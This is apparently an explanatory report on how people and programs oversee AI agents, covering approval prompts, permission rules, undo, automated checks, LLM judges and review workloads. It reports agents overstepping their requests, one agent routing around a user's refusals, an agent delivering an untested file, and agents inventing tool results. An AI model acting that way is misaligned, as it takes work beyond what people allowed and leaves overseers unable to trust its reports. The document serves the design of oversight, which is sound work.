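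One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 of the necessary actions run and left the rest for the group to approve or deny. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
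|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

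Participants mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance. The four categories were also broad, so someone who wants an agent to book a taxi, for example, can't forbid it to spend money.

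It isn't clear why these participants approved so many requests. The comparison of approval rates includes only the actions that their own rules sent back to them for approval. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap in blocking when she excluded them. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so users' sense of control doesn't indicate how much overreach they are stopping.

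In Yan's study, the group that reviewed every action blocked nearly 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw each action described in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of them about overreach. They also refused about 6% of the necessary actions. The tasks were very different, as were the people and actions, so it's unclear from these results how much the plain descriptions helped.

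### What could replace the constant prompts

The main alternatives are fewer prompts, prompts that show effects, approval of plans, and checkpoints with undo. Applied to the invoice-renaming program, they differ in what the bookkeeper would see:

| Remedy | What she would see | How an invoice could still get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | No prompts for reading files, but one for the program | She approves the program unread |
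| A prompt that shows effects | "47 files before, 46 after" | She overlooks the difference |
| Approval of the plan | "Rename the invoices by date and supplier" | The plan is sensible and the program has a fault |
| Checkpoint and undo | The renamed files, with the old version saved | She notices after deleting the saved version |

**Fewer prompts.** The cost rule shows why the number of prompts matters. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of damage, and answering a prompt costs 15 cents of a person's time. At the 17% detection rate that testers had early in a session, each prompt prevents an average of 17 cents of damage, slightly more than it costs. At a 5% rate, it prevents 5 cents of damage, a third of its cost.

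Removing harmless prompts saves time, but people may not use that time to check the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, the second group had eight fewer prompts than the first and still saw every overreach action, but it blocked no more of these actions than the first group did. A day of 18 actions may be too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help in longer sessions.

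A tool could decide which prompts to drop by learning from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the user wants. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, bases its prompts on which files a command tries to reach, not on what the command looks like. An agent can work freely inside the project folder, and the user gets a prompt when a command tries to reach a protected file elsewhere. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers to prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about as many tasks either way.

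**Prompts that show effects.** If the software first found out what a command would do, its prompt could tell the bookkeeper that one of her invoices is about to disappear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this with language models as approvers, and reports that an approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks when it had only a prediction of a command's effects, but 1.0% when it had the observed effects. The same model made the prediction after reading the command and the files it referred to. Running the command where its changes can't yet do damage, and recording what it changes, therefore gives an approver much better evidence than guessing from the text.

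The effect of some actions is clear only from earlier steps. Suppose a user lets an agent send her auditor a summary but not the individual invoice rows. The agent builds a file from the rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and the approval prompt for this last step looks fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that quotes the user's original instructions, shows the file's history and states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare it with her instructions herself.

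It is less certain whether such screens help people catch more errors. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future studies, and ask whether previews would improve decisions or only increase confidence. The second possibility is a real concern because, in studies of finished work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the displays raised people's confidence without clearly helping them catch more errors.

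**Approval of plans.** Reviewing a plan is the right time to object that the agent has misunderstood the request or intends to change too much. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often intervene because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. But people can't check a plan's effects on their files until the agent has written the commands. A reviewer who approved "rename the invoices" would have no reason to expect a missing file.

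An agent can also go beyond a plan without breaking any permission rule. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Denying a command stops only that command, so a user who objects to the goal has to say so.

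**Checkpoints and undo.** Undo reduces L in the cost rule, so a person can safely let more actions run without a prompt. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent which files each command changed. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks, but with it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

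In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. In one of these, a deployment program copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected these changes before they became final, but the test had no human reviewers, so it didn't measure how many people would have noticed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to notice.

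Many developers rely on Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive. An agent can even delete Git's history. Of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved files outside the project. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

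Some actions have effects that no saved copy can reverse. *Shall We Approve?* compared approval based on observed effects with a YoloFS set-up in which the agent had to undo its own mistakes afterwards. Agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with approval beforehand, compared with 22.5% with undo. The undo set-up left slightly more harm than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can recall a password or key once an agent has sent it. For the same reason, Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to ask the user before an agent reads such secrets.

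It would therefore make sense to reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo, but these can be difficult to identify. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by reversibility. When an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 of them, only 75 matched the original list. Tests with files, databases and browsers showed that recovery also depends on what somebody saved beforehand and what has changed since. For example, a deletion may be permanent unless the folder has a backup.

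Even so, sorting actions this way may add few interruptions. In recorded agent runs, a guard that Waghmare and Sufi based on their classes stopped the relevant action in all 29 runs with a traceable attack. A rule that only separated reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But it only controls when a person is asked, and that person can still approve the action by reflex.

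The bookkeeper can apply the same distinction without special software. She can copy the folder before the agent renames her invoices and count the files afterward, which is quicker than reading the program's code and more likely to reveal the missing invoice. If the agent wants to email a file to her auditor, a copy won't help, so she should open the attachment before approving the email.

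## Automated checks and how they compare with human ones

A program could count the bookkeeper's renamed invoices in less than a second and would be as accurate on the hundredth folder as on the first. But it checks only what somebody told it to check, and only against the evidence it receives. The table lists six kinds of automated check, from the most mechanical to the least.

| Check | What it needs | An error it catches | An error it can't see |
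|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and counts | The files before and after | An invoice that the agent overwrote | A wrong amount in a ledger with the right number of rows |
| Repeating a calculation or tool call | The same inputs, and a tool that gives the same result twice | A sum that the model got wrong | A listing tool that always stops at 20 files |
| Comparing states | Copies from before and after, and a list of expected changes | A supplier's name altered in an old row | A wrong answer to a question, which changes no file |
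| Looking up values | The answer and the tool outputs | An invented amount | A real amount next to the wrong supplier |
| LLM judge | The answer, and whatever evidence somebody supplies | A wrong reason for a correct fact | Anything missing from that evidence |
| Second agent | The request, and its own access to the files | Invoices that the first agent never opened | An error that both agents make |

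### Hashes, counts and repeated calls

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Renaming a file leaves its hash the same, but changing a single character in it produces a completely different one. In the renaming job, a program can store the 47 hashes beforehand and calculate them again afterwards. If the agent has overwritten an invoice, its hash will be missing from the second list. The bookkeeper then knows which invoice to restore, whereas a count tells her only that one is gone. (She still needs the count, because two identical files have the same hash.)

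Hashes can also show whether an agent tested the file it delivered. In the *AgentSWE* case, GPT-5.6 Sol tested several versions of a file and then delivered a different one. A harness that recorded the file's hash at every test would have found no match for the final version.

Comparing hashes can show that a file changed, but not whether the change was correct. A ledger gets a new hash whether an agent enters the right amounts or the wrong ones. Saving a PDF again can also change its hash even if every page looks the same, so a strict comparison may reject a harmless copy.

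Repeating the agent's work tests more of the content but can also repeat the error. A program that adds up the 20 amounts again will get €24,850, and one that repeats the listing call will get the same 20 names. To find the other 27 invoices, a program has to list the files another way, such as through the operating system instead of the agent's tool.

Repeating tool calls works best when a tool always gives the same output for the same request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) analysed 33,583 traces in which 13 agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. He reran 10,396 of the recorded calls, and every one returned the output in the trace, apart from dates that depended on the day of the run.

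Repeating a tool call as a check is mainly useful for calls that only read data, and only if the data hasn't changed. A real weather service might give a different temperature an hour later, and repeating a payment would pay the supplier twice.

### Comparing the state before and after

In Agent-Diff, the benchmark of office tasks, Pysklo and colleagues score agents by what they changed. Their software copies the application's database before and after each run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or altered. Each task comes with a list of expected changes. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a text about an economic crisis and add the tag "Latin_America" to the other copy if it mentions Argentina. Any change that isn't on the list fails the whole task, except in fields such as "last updated" that update automatically.

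For the bookkeeper's ledger, the list could be "47 rows added, none deleted, none altered". A program that compares the ledger with yesterday's copy would flag the supplier's name that the agent "corrected" in a row from March. It would not flag the invoice that the agent entered twice in place of another, because the ledger still gained 47 rows. Adding a rule that every invoice number in the folder must appear exactly once in the ledger would catch that error.

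Writing a list of expected changes takes time. Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft tasks and expected changes, and people then reviewed them. Reading the actual changes may be quicker for a single job, but a firm that enters invoices every month can reuse its list. In a real office, colleagues may also edit the ledger while the agent is working, and the program would report their edits as errors. Agent-Diff avoids this by giving each run its own copy of the database.

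A state comparison also ignores the report. An agent that made all the right changes and then described them wrongly would pass.

### Testing the tools, parameters, state and answer

Gurram's validator, a program without a language model, combines a state comparison with three other tests. It works out from the user's request what the agent should have done, and then checks the trace for four things:

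- tools: the agent ran every call that the task required, in the right order where the order matters;
- parameters: the calls used the right city, date, patient or product;
- state: the agent made exactly the changes that the task required (this applies only to tasks that change something);
- answer: the answer gives every required value, and each temperature, price, date or name in it comes from the right tool output or from the request.

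The answer test allows for averages, unit conversions and small rounding differences. A run counts as correct only if it passes every test that applies. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London and the agent looks up Manchester. The run passes the tool test because the agent called the weather tool, but it fails the parameter test because the call was for the wrong city. It also fails the answer test if the agent reports Manchester's temperature.

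Gurram compared the validator with a cruder method from earlier versions of his study. That method accepts an answer if the first 20 characters of a stored reference text appear near the beginning of the answer, or if the answer contains any of the reference's first three words of more than three letters. But many references only describe the task. When the reference is "Weather analysis for Mumbai", any answer containing "Mumbai" passes, whatever temperature it gives.

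On the same 306 traces from Gemini-2.0-Flash, the crude method accepted 63.4% of the answers and the validator accepted 5.6%. The model ran no tools in 94% of these traces. The crude method was also more lenient with five other models. It was stricter only with o3-mini, where it accepted 54.3% of the answers and the validator accepted 77.1%, though on only 35 traces. Someone choosing between these two models by the crude score would therefore have wrongly picked Gemini-2.0-Flash.

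A validator's accuracy depends on its list of what the agent should have done. The task files contained such lists, but in 360 of 945 tasks the list contradicted the request, for example by naming a different product. Scoring with these lists would have lowered the models' average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. Gurram instead derived the expected calls from the request, which was possible because the requests followed 38 templates. Real users don't follow templates, so someone would have to specify the expected calls for each kind of job.

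The validator also finds values by fixed text patterns and does not tie each value to what it describes, so an answer that swapped the temperatures of two cities could pass. Gurram developed the patterns while looking at some of the same traces, so the validator may work less well on others. The study is a single-author preprint that used simulated tools and older models such as GPT-4o.

### Results that no tool returned

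In the same study, Gurram measured how often agents reported a tool result without having run any tool. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule used to detect such reports missed about a third of those an LLM judge flagged.

The design of the harness caused much of the problem. The model was meant to write an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, and then wait for the output. But the harness let the model keep writing after the action, and many models went straight on to a final answer with a made-up temperature. The harness accepted this answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model ran no tool, the model had written an action and a final answer together.

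The percentages therefore don't measure how often these models invent results in other products. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its own built-in format for tool calls. A harness can prevent most of these invented results by rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not yet run. A program can also check finished traces with very little compute. If the answer reports a search but the trace contains no completed call, the agent has no evidence for what it reported.

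### Looking up each value in the tool outputs

A program can check whether each number, name and file path in an answer appears in the tool outputs, even if nobody has specified the right tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested such a rule in *AgentLTL*. They asked three models where certain functions and classes are defined in 16 public software projects, and let the models list folders and read files to find out. An answer passed only if every name, path and number that the rule recognised appeared in some tool output.

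This can expose answers that come from the model's memory. With the normal prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of its runs, but all of those answers failed the rule. Elkoussy and Perez think that the models often remembered the code from their training. The share of correct answers fell from 52% for popular projects to 24% for obscure ones, which fits that explanation, though the obscure projects may also differ in size and complexity. An answer from memory can become wrong when somebody moves the function to another file.

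Refusals also pass automatically, because they contain no names or numbers to look up. When the prompt told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but most of the additional passes from the two larger models were refusals. A program that reports the share of supported answers should therefore count refusals separately.

Calculated values cause the opposite problem. The bookkeeper's correct total of €61,300 appears in no tool output, because the model added it up. Gurram tested a simple monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned. This rule stopped GPT-4o-mini's answer on 62 tasks. Without the monitor, the model had answered only 24% of those tasks wrongly, compared with 56% of all tasks, so withholding answers at random would have stopped more errors. One reason was that the monitor mistook the numbering of lists and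 the parts of dates for values. (These two percentages rest on the crude text-matching method, so they are rough.)

A checking program should therefore recalculate totals and averages, and look up only the values that the model was supposed to copy. Even then, it can't detect a value that was copied correctly but described wrongly. If an agent reads "Found 20 files" and reports that the folder holds 20 invoices, the report passes the look-up because the number matches.

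Elkoussy and Perez also describe rules about the order of an agent's steps, such as "every search must lead to a citation" or "the agent must check for drug conflicts before recommending a treatment". A program can test these rules on a finished trace and block some violations before a tool call runs. These checks catch a skipped step even when the answer is right, but someone who knows the work has to write the rules.

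### LLM judges with and without the trace

An LLM judge can answer questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a summary gives the right reason for a decision. Its verdict depends heavily on the evidence it receives.

Gurram tested LLM judges that saw the answer and the task description but not the trace. He changed one value in an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester, so that the tool returned data for the wrong city. He compared 1,085 such runs with runs of the same tasks without the change. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the validator, but only from 67.2% to 69.7% according to the majority verdict of three LLM judges.

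Without the tool output, a judge can't determine whether 14 degrees is the temperature in London or in Manchester. The judges also rejected many answers that the validator accepted, which is why their share of wrong answers was already so high without the change. The wording of the question also affected the results. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

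Giving a judge the trace does not make it equivalent to a mechanical check. Elkoussy and Perez gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the question, the full trace and the answer, and asked whether the trace supported every factual claim. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers, while their look-up rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, with a kappa of only 0.09. Two checks that accepted answers at random at these rates would agree on 75%, because both would reject most of them.

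Elkoussy and Perez's percentages, including 77.6% agreement between the rule and the judge, imply that both checks accepted about 2.5% of the answers and that the judge accepted another 4% that failed the rule. More than half of the answers the judge accepted therefore contained something the rule did not match to any tool output. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The judge may have recognised a file path written in a different form, or missed an invented one. The figures don't show which check was right more often.

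### Why a judge can share the agent's error

A judge that reads the same misleading output as the agent tends to accept the agent's mistake. Jeffries showed this with the archive search that matched 4,772 documents and displayed 20. He wrote a false answer claiming that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and gave it to three LLM judges together with the tool output. All three accepted the answer when the output began "Found 20 document(s)", and all three rejected it when the opening labeled the documents as the first 20 of 4,772. The answer and the 20 listed documents were the same both times.

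Jeffries repeated the test with 30 false answers about incomplete lists, partly searched documents and estimated page numbers:

| Wording of the tool output | Verdicts that accepted the false answer |
|---|---|
| Misleading | 90 of 90 |
| Complete, with a notice of what was missing or uncertain | 0 of 90 |

A person who read only the answer and the misleading output would have had no reason to object either. A more capable model might suspect a limit, but it still couldn't know about the other 4,752 documents.

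A notice doesn't help with every error. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number is also the number of an unrelated scan. In ten further false answers, Jeffries presented a document number as a scan number. The judges accepted these answers in 18 of 30 verdicts when the output did not label the numbers, and in 14 of 30 when it did. He recommends having the software reject the wrong kind of number, which a simple mechanical check can do reliably.

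### A second agent that inspects the files

A second agent with its own access to the files can find evidence that the first agent never received. Jeffries had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code inspect the source code of his archive system and compare what each tool did with the output the model received. Both agents found the two faults that were still present. Together they reported twelve more, including one in a search tool that retrieved five results but showed only three.

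He then used the same instructions on two open-source agent systems. In OpenClaw, the audit found a tool that reports a message as "not found" when it has searched only the recent history. In Hermes, it found one that cuts long lines without marking the cut. The OpenClaw maintainers accepted a fix.

Correcting a tool's output prevents the same error in every later report, so a thorough audit can be far more useful than checking one answer. But Jeffries already knew his own system's faults when he wrote the instructions. The test also can't show how many faults the agents missed.

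A second agent can also check individual results while a person decides what it should look at. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for data analysis. When the user highlights a result and clicks "Help me verify", the system proposes several checks, and the user picks one. The system then inspects the reports, code and data behind the result and, if necessary, writes and runs a small program without changing the original analysis.

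In the paper's example, a sales manager highlights a forecasting model's R² score of 0.9296 and has it recalculated. (R² measures how closely the predictions match the actual sales, and 1 is a perfect match.) The score comes out the same, but this shows only that the arithmetic is right. The agent had earlier deleted every row with a missing value, including sales records that were still useful, and recalculating the score would not have revealed this. The manager knew about the deletion because another part of the system, which looks for suspicious steps, had already displayed a warning.

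Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people in three groups of five. Each person had to get an agent to build two sound analyses:

| What participants used | Tasks completed correctly | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's raw logs | 5 of 10 | 26.2 |
| DiLLS, an earlier system with summaries and warnings | 9 of 10 | 18.6 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17.0 |

The small difference in time between MUSE and DiLLS could be due to chance. MUSE users were more confident in their results, but they used the verification function only five times in total, so the study can't show how well the function catches errors.

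MUSE users fixed an average of 2.8 problems each, compared with 0.8 for users of DiLLS, which gave similar warnings but had no built-in way to fix the problems. Users mostly acted on warnings about method that came with an obvious fix, such as a warning that a model had been tested on only one part of the data. They rarely acted on warnings about what the data meant, which were harder to settle without knowledge of the subject. For example, a system can point out that the agent has assumed a column contains net prices, but someone who knows the firm's data has to confirm whether it does.

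### People who lacked the evidence

The testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands could at least see the dangerous command, but the people in Gurram's study did not have the tool results. He asked three people to label 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and gave them the same task descriptions that the LLM judges received, such as "Event deleted". All three agreed on 91 of the answers.

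The validator could assess 85 of these answers, and it disagreed with the majority of the labellers on 18. Gurram compared the disputed answers with the replayed tool outputs. The evidence supported the validator in 16 cases and the labellers in none, and two cases were ambiguous. (Only one person made these decisions.)

In eight of the 18 cases, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. In four others, the agent correctly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that did not exist. The labellers marked these refusals as wrong because the description implied the agent should have carried out the action.

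This comparison shows that agreement between several reviewers is weak evidence if they all lack the same information. A fourth labeller with the same task descriptions would not have helped. The comparison doesn't show that programs judge better than people, because the labellers would probably have noticed that some traces contained no tool results if they had been given the traces.

### Clinicians and an automated record check

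Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested a system against clinicians who had access to the patient's notes. For each of 100 patients, they used two summaries of a hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. VeriFact splits a summary into single statements, searches the patient's record for the facts most relevant to each one, and has an LLM judge decide whether those facts support the statement.

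In one example, VeriFact flagged three of the 30 statements in a summary. One was that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the patient needed the tube for a procedure.

Three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements. Their agreement with one another was highest, at 88.5%, for single claims from summaries the model had written. VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' final verdict, which came from a majority vote and further review, in up to 92.7% of cases. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system is therefore better than the average clinician at checking such statements.

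These two percentages are not directly comparable. When three clinicians split two to one, two of them agree with the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. If nearly all disagreements were two-to-one splits, 88.5% agreement between pairs means that the average clinician agreed with the majority about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact. This figure overstates the clinicians' reliability, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. VeriFact may be roughly as reliable as a single clinician, but the published comparison doesn't show that it is better.

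Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors the system catches. In a summary with 30 statements, a disagreement rate of 7.3% means that about two verdicts differ from the clinicians', and VeriFact flagged only three statements in the example. Both could be false alarms, in which case most of its flags would be wrong, or both could be missed errors, in which case the summary would contain almost twice as many errors as VeriFact flagged.

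The clinicians agreed least about possible errors. Among single claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician marked as unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way makes disagreement more likely, but agreement would be 33% if the clinicians had split two to one on every claim, so they seem to have agreed unanimously on very few errors.

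A check against a record can also reject true statements. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries had spoken with patients and colleagues and had seen notes that were missing from the data, so some of what they wrote had no support in the record VeriFact searched. VeriFact marks a statement "not addressed" when the retrieved facts neither support nor contradict it, but a person has to find out whether the statement is false or the record is incomplete.

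VeriFact starts from the statements in a summary, so it can't find omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a check that can. Clinicians list the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several language models vote on whether each fact is there. The models' votes agreed closely with the majority of a panel of seven physicians (a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert). This method lets clinicians decide which facts matter, such as a new allergy, and uses models to look for them in hundreds of summaries.

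Speed is the clearest advantage of automated checks. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 verdicts, or almost two and a half minutes each. At that rate, checking a summary with 30 statements would take more than an hour, which few doctors could spare before signing it. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which a judge rated a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The ratings were similar, but two reviewers can give a summary the same overall rating even if they notice different errors.

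### What to leave to a program and what to ask a person

Programs are best at checks where someone can define a correct result in advance. They can run these on every file and every report because each check uses almost no resources. People have to define the correct result, judge how much a discrepancy matters, and supply facts that none of the files contain.

| Claim | What a program can do | What a person has to do | Evidence needed |
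|---|---|---|---|
| "I renamed all 47 invoices." | Compare the hashes | Restore any missing file | Hashes from before the renaming |
| "All 47 invoices come to €61,300." | List the files with another tool and add up the amounts | Decide whether paid invoices belong in the total | The folder itself |
| "I updated the ledger." | List all changes and flag unexpected ones | Specify the expected changes | A copy from before the work |
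| "The summary covers the main terms of the contract." | Look for each term on a list | Write the list | The whole contract |
| "The patient needed a breathing tube because of septic shock." | Find the relevant notes and flag a conflict | Read the notes and decide | The full patient record |

An LLM judge is most useful for claims like the last two, where the wording varies too much for a fixed rule. It can flag the statements that most need a person's attention, but its approval is weak evidence if it received only the agent's answer, or an output that the harness had shortened. The judge should receive the request, the complete tool outputs and the source document. A person checking a flagged statement should read the source passage as well as the judge's explanation, because explanations led many people in the CSIRO experiment to accept wrong answers.

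An automated check also needs a way to report that it can't reach a result. Gurram's validator leaves out tasks if it can't determine the right calls from the request. If a program instead treats missing evidence as a pass, its results will look best for the jobs with the poorest records. When the bookkeeper's program has no copy of the ledger from before the agent's work, it should report "not checked" so she can decide whether to go through the ledger herself.

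## Organising the review: who checks, when and on what evidence

When an automated check returns "not checked", a person has to check the output instead. A bookkeeper who works alone will do it herself, but a team has to agree beforehand who checks which outputs, what evidence that person receives and whether they can stop the work. Otherwise everyone may assume that a colleague has checked.

### Which outputs go to a person

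Suppose the bookkeeper's firm now has agents write reports, extract data from invoices and reorganise files, and its staff can spend 20 hours a week on review. The table shows one way to divide that time, using invented volumes and times.

| Output | Automatic check | Who reviews it, and when | What the reviewer receives | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a client | Recalculate every figure | The accountant who signs it, always before it goes out | The source documents and a list of files the agent didn't open | 30 × 20 = 600 |
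| Internal summary | Look up names and numbers in the source | A colleague, if the program flags it or it falls in a 5% random sample | The full document, with the cited passages marked | 15 × 6 = 90 |
| Extracted invoice fields | Find duplicates, missing invoices and totals that don't add up | The bookkeeper, for flagged fields and 60 random ones | The invoice next to the extracted value | 100 × 1 = 100 |
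| New or changed bank account number | Compare with the supplier list | The payments manager, always before payment | The invoice and the supplier's old details | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| File change that the firm can undo | Compare hashes and counts | Whoever requested it, if something doesn't match | A list of changes and the saved copy | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Permanent deletion, or an email to an outsider | Hold until approved | The owner of the files, always before it runs | The exact files and recipients | 12 × 10 = 120 |

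Programs check every output. Under the cost rule, people also review every output where an error would be expensive or hard to reverse. For the rest, people review the outputs the programs flag and a random sample. The sample gives the firm some idea of what the programs miss. If a program can't complete its check, the output counts as flagged.

The reviews take 1,040 minutes, or 17 hours and 20 minutes, so they fit into the 20 hours available. If the agents produce twice as much, the same rules require almost 35 hours of review. Reviewers who still have only 20 hours would have to cut the time per item by about 42%. Each client report would then get about eleven and a half minutes instead of 20, though the firm's records would still show that an accountant had reviewed it.

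The work that most needs review doesn't always get it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI received no explicit review before project teams closed them. Contributors who owned little of the code got such requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect contributors with little ownership to get more scrutiny, since they know the code less well, although they may have taken on simpler tasks.

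Some developers use AI to decide what to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of respondents used it to choose between changes and 13% to choose between whole pull requests. This saves time, but reviewers will see an error in a change the model ranked as unimportant only if a random sample includes it.

### When output grows faster than review

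A mid-sized software company has already lived through a doubling of this kind. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, using AI. (Merging a pull request means accepting the proposed changes into the shared code.) He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, the average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 it was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. (This comparison covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.)

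The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
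| *Derived:* number without human review, per 100 earlier pull requests | 11 | 99 |
| *Derived:* number with a written human comment, per 100 earlier pull requests | 39 | 65 |

The last two rows are the shares multiplied by the growth in volume, which assumes that both cover roughly the same months. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the period, and 32% of 310 is 99. Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

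Much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a correct change may need no comment, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully or just clicked "approve".

The company's usual quality figures hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that quality held, for several reasons:

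- Reviewers decide what to merge, so the merge rate stays high if they become more lenient.
- A revert requires that somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the whole change instead of repairing it.
- Reverts may lag behind a rapid rise in new code, which lowers their share for a while.
- Neither figure covers code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but they could match these later pull requests to the AI-written code only by repository, not by file.

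When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Human review declined across the whole process, partly because the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked more broadly, at 224 organisations that publish AI code, and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the data was weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs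 of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in common use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

A reviewer with enough time can still let the model's answer steer her. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure for accountants that is meant to prevent this. It has four stages:

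1. The accountant records her own estimate, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100%. The interface hides the model's answer until she has done so.
2. She sees the model's conclusion, with a source for each claim and a list of missing information and open assumptions.
3. She states how far she agrees, what evidence she or the model consulted that the other didn't, and where her reasoning differs.
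4. She signs a final conclusion, which goes into a record together with everything from the first three stages.

For example, an accountant might have to decide whether a company can survive the next year. If she reads a confident memo first, she may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has already written that the loan due in March worries her, she will notice when the memo doesn't mention it.

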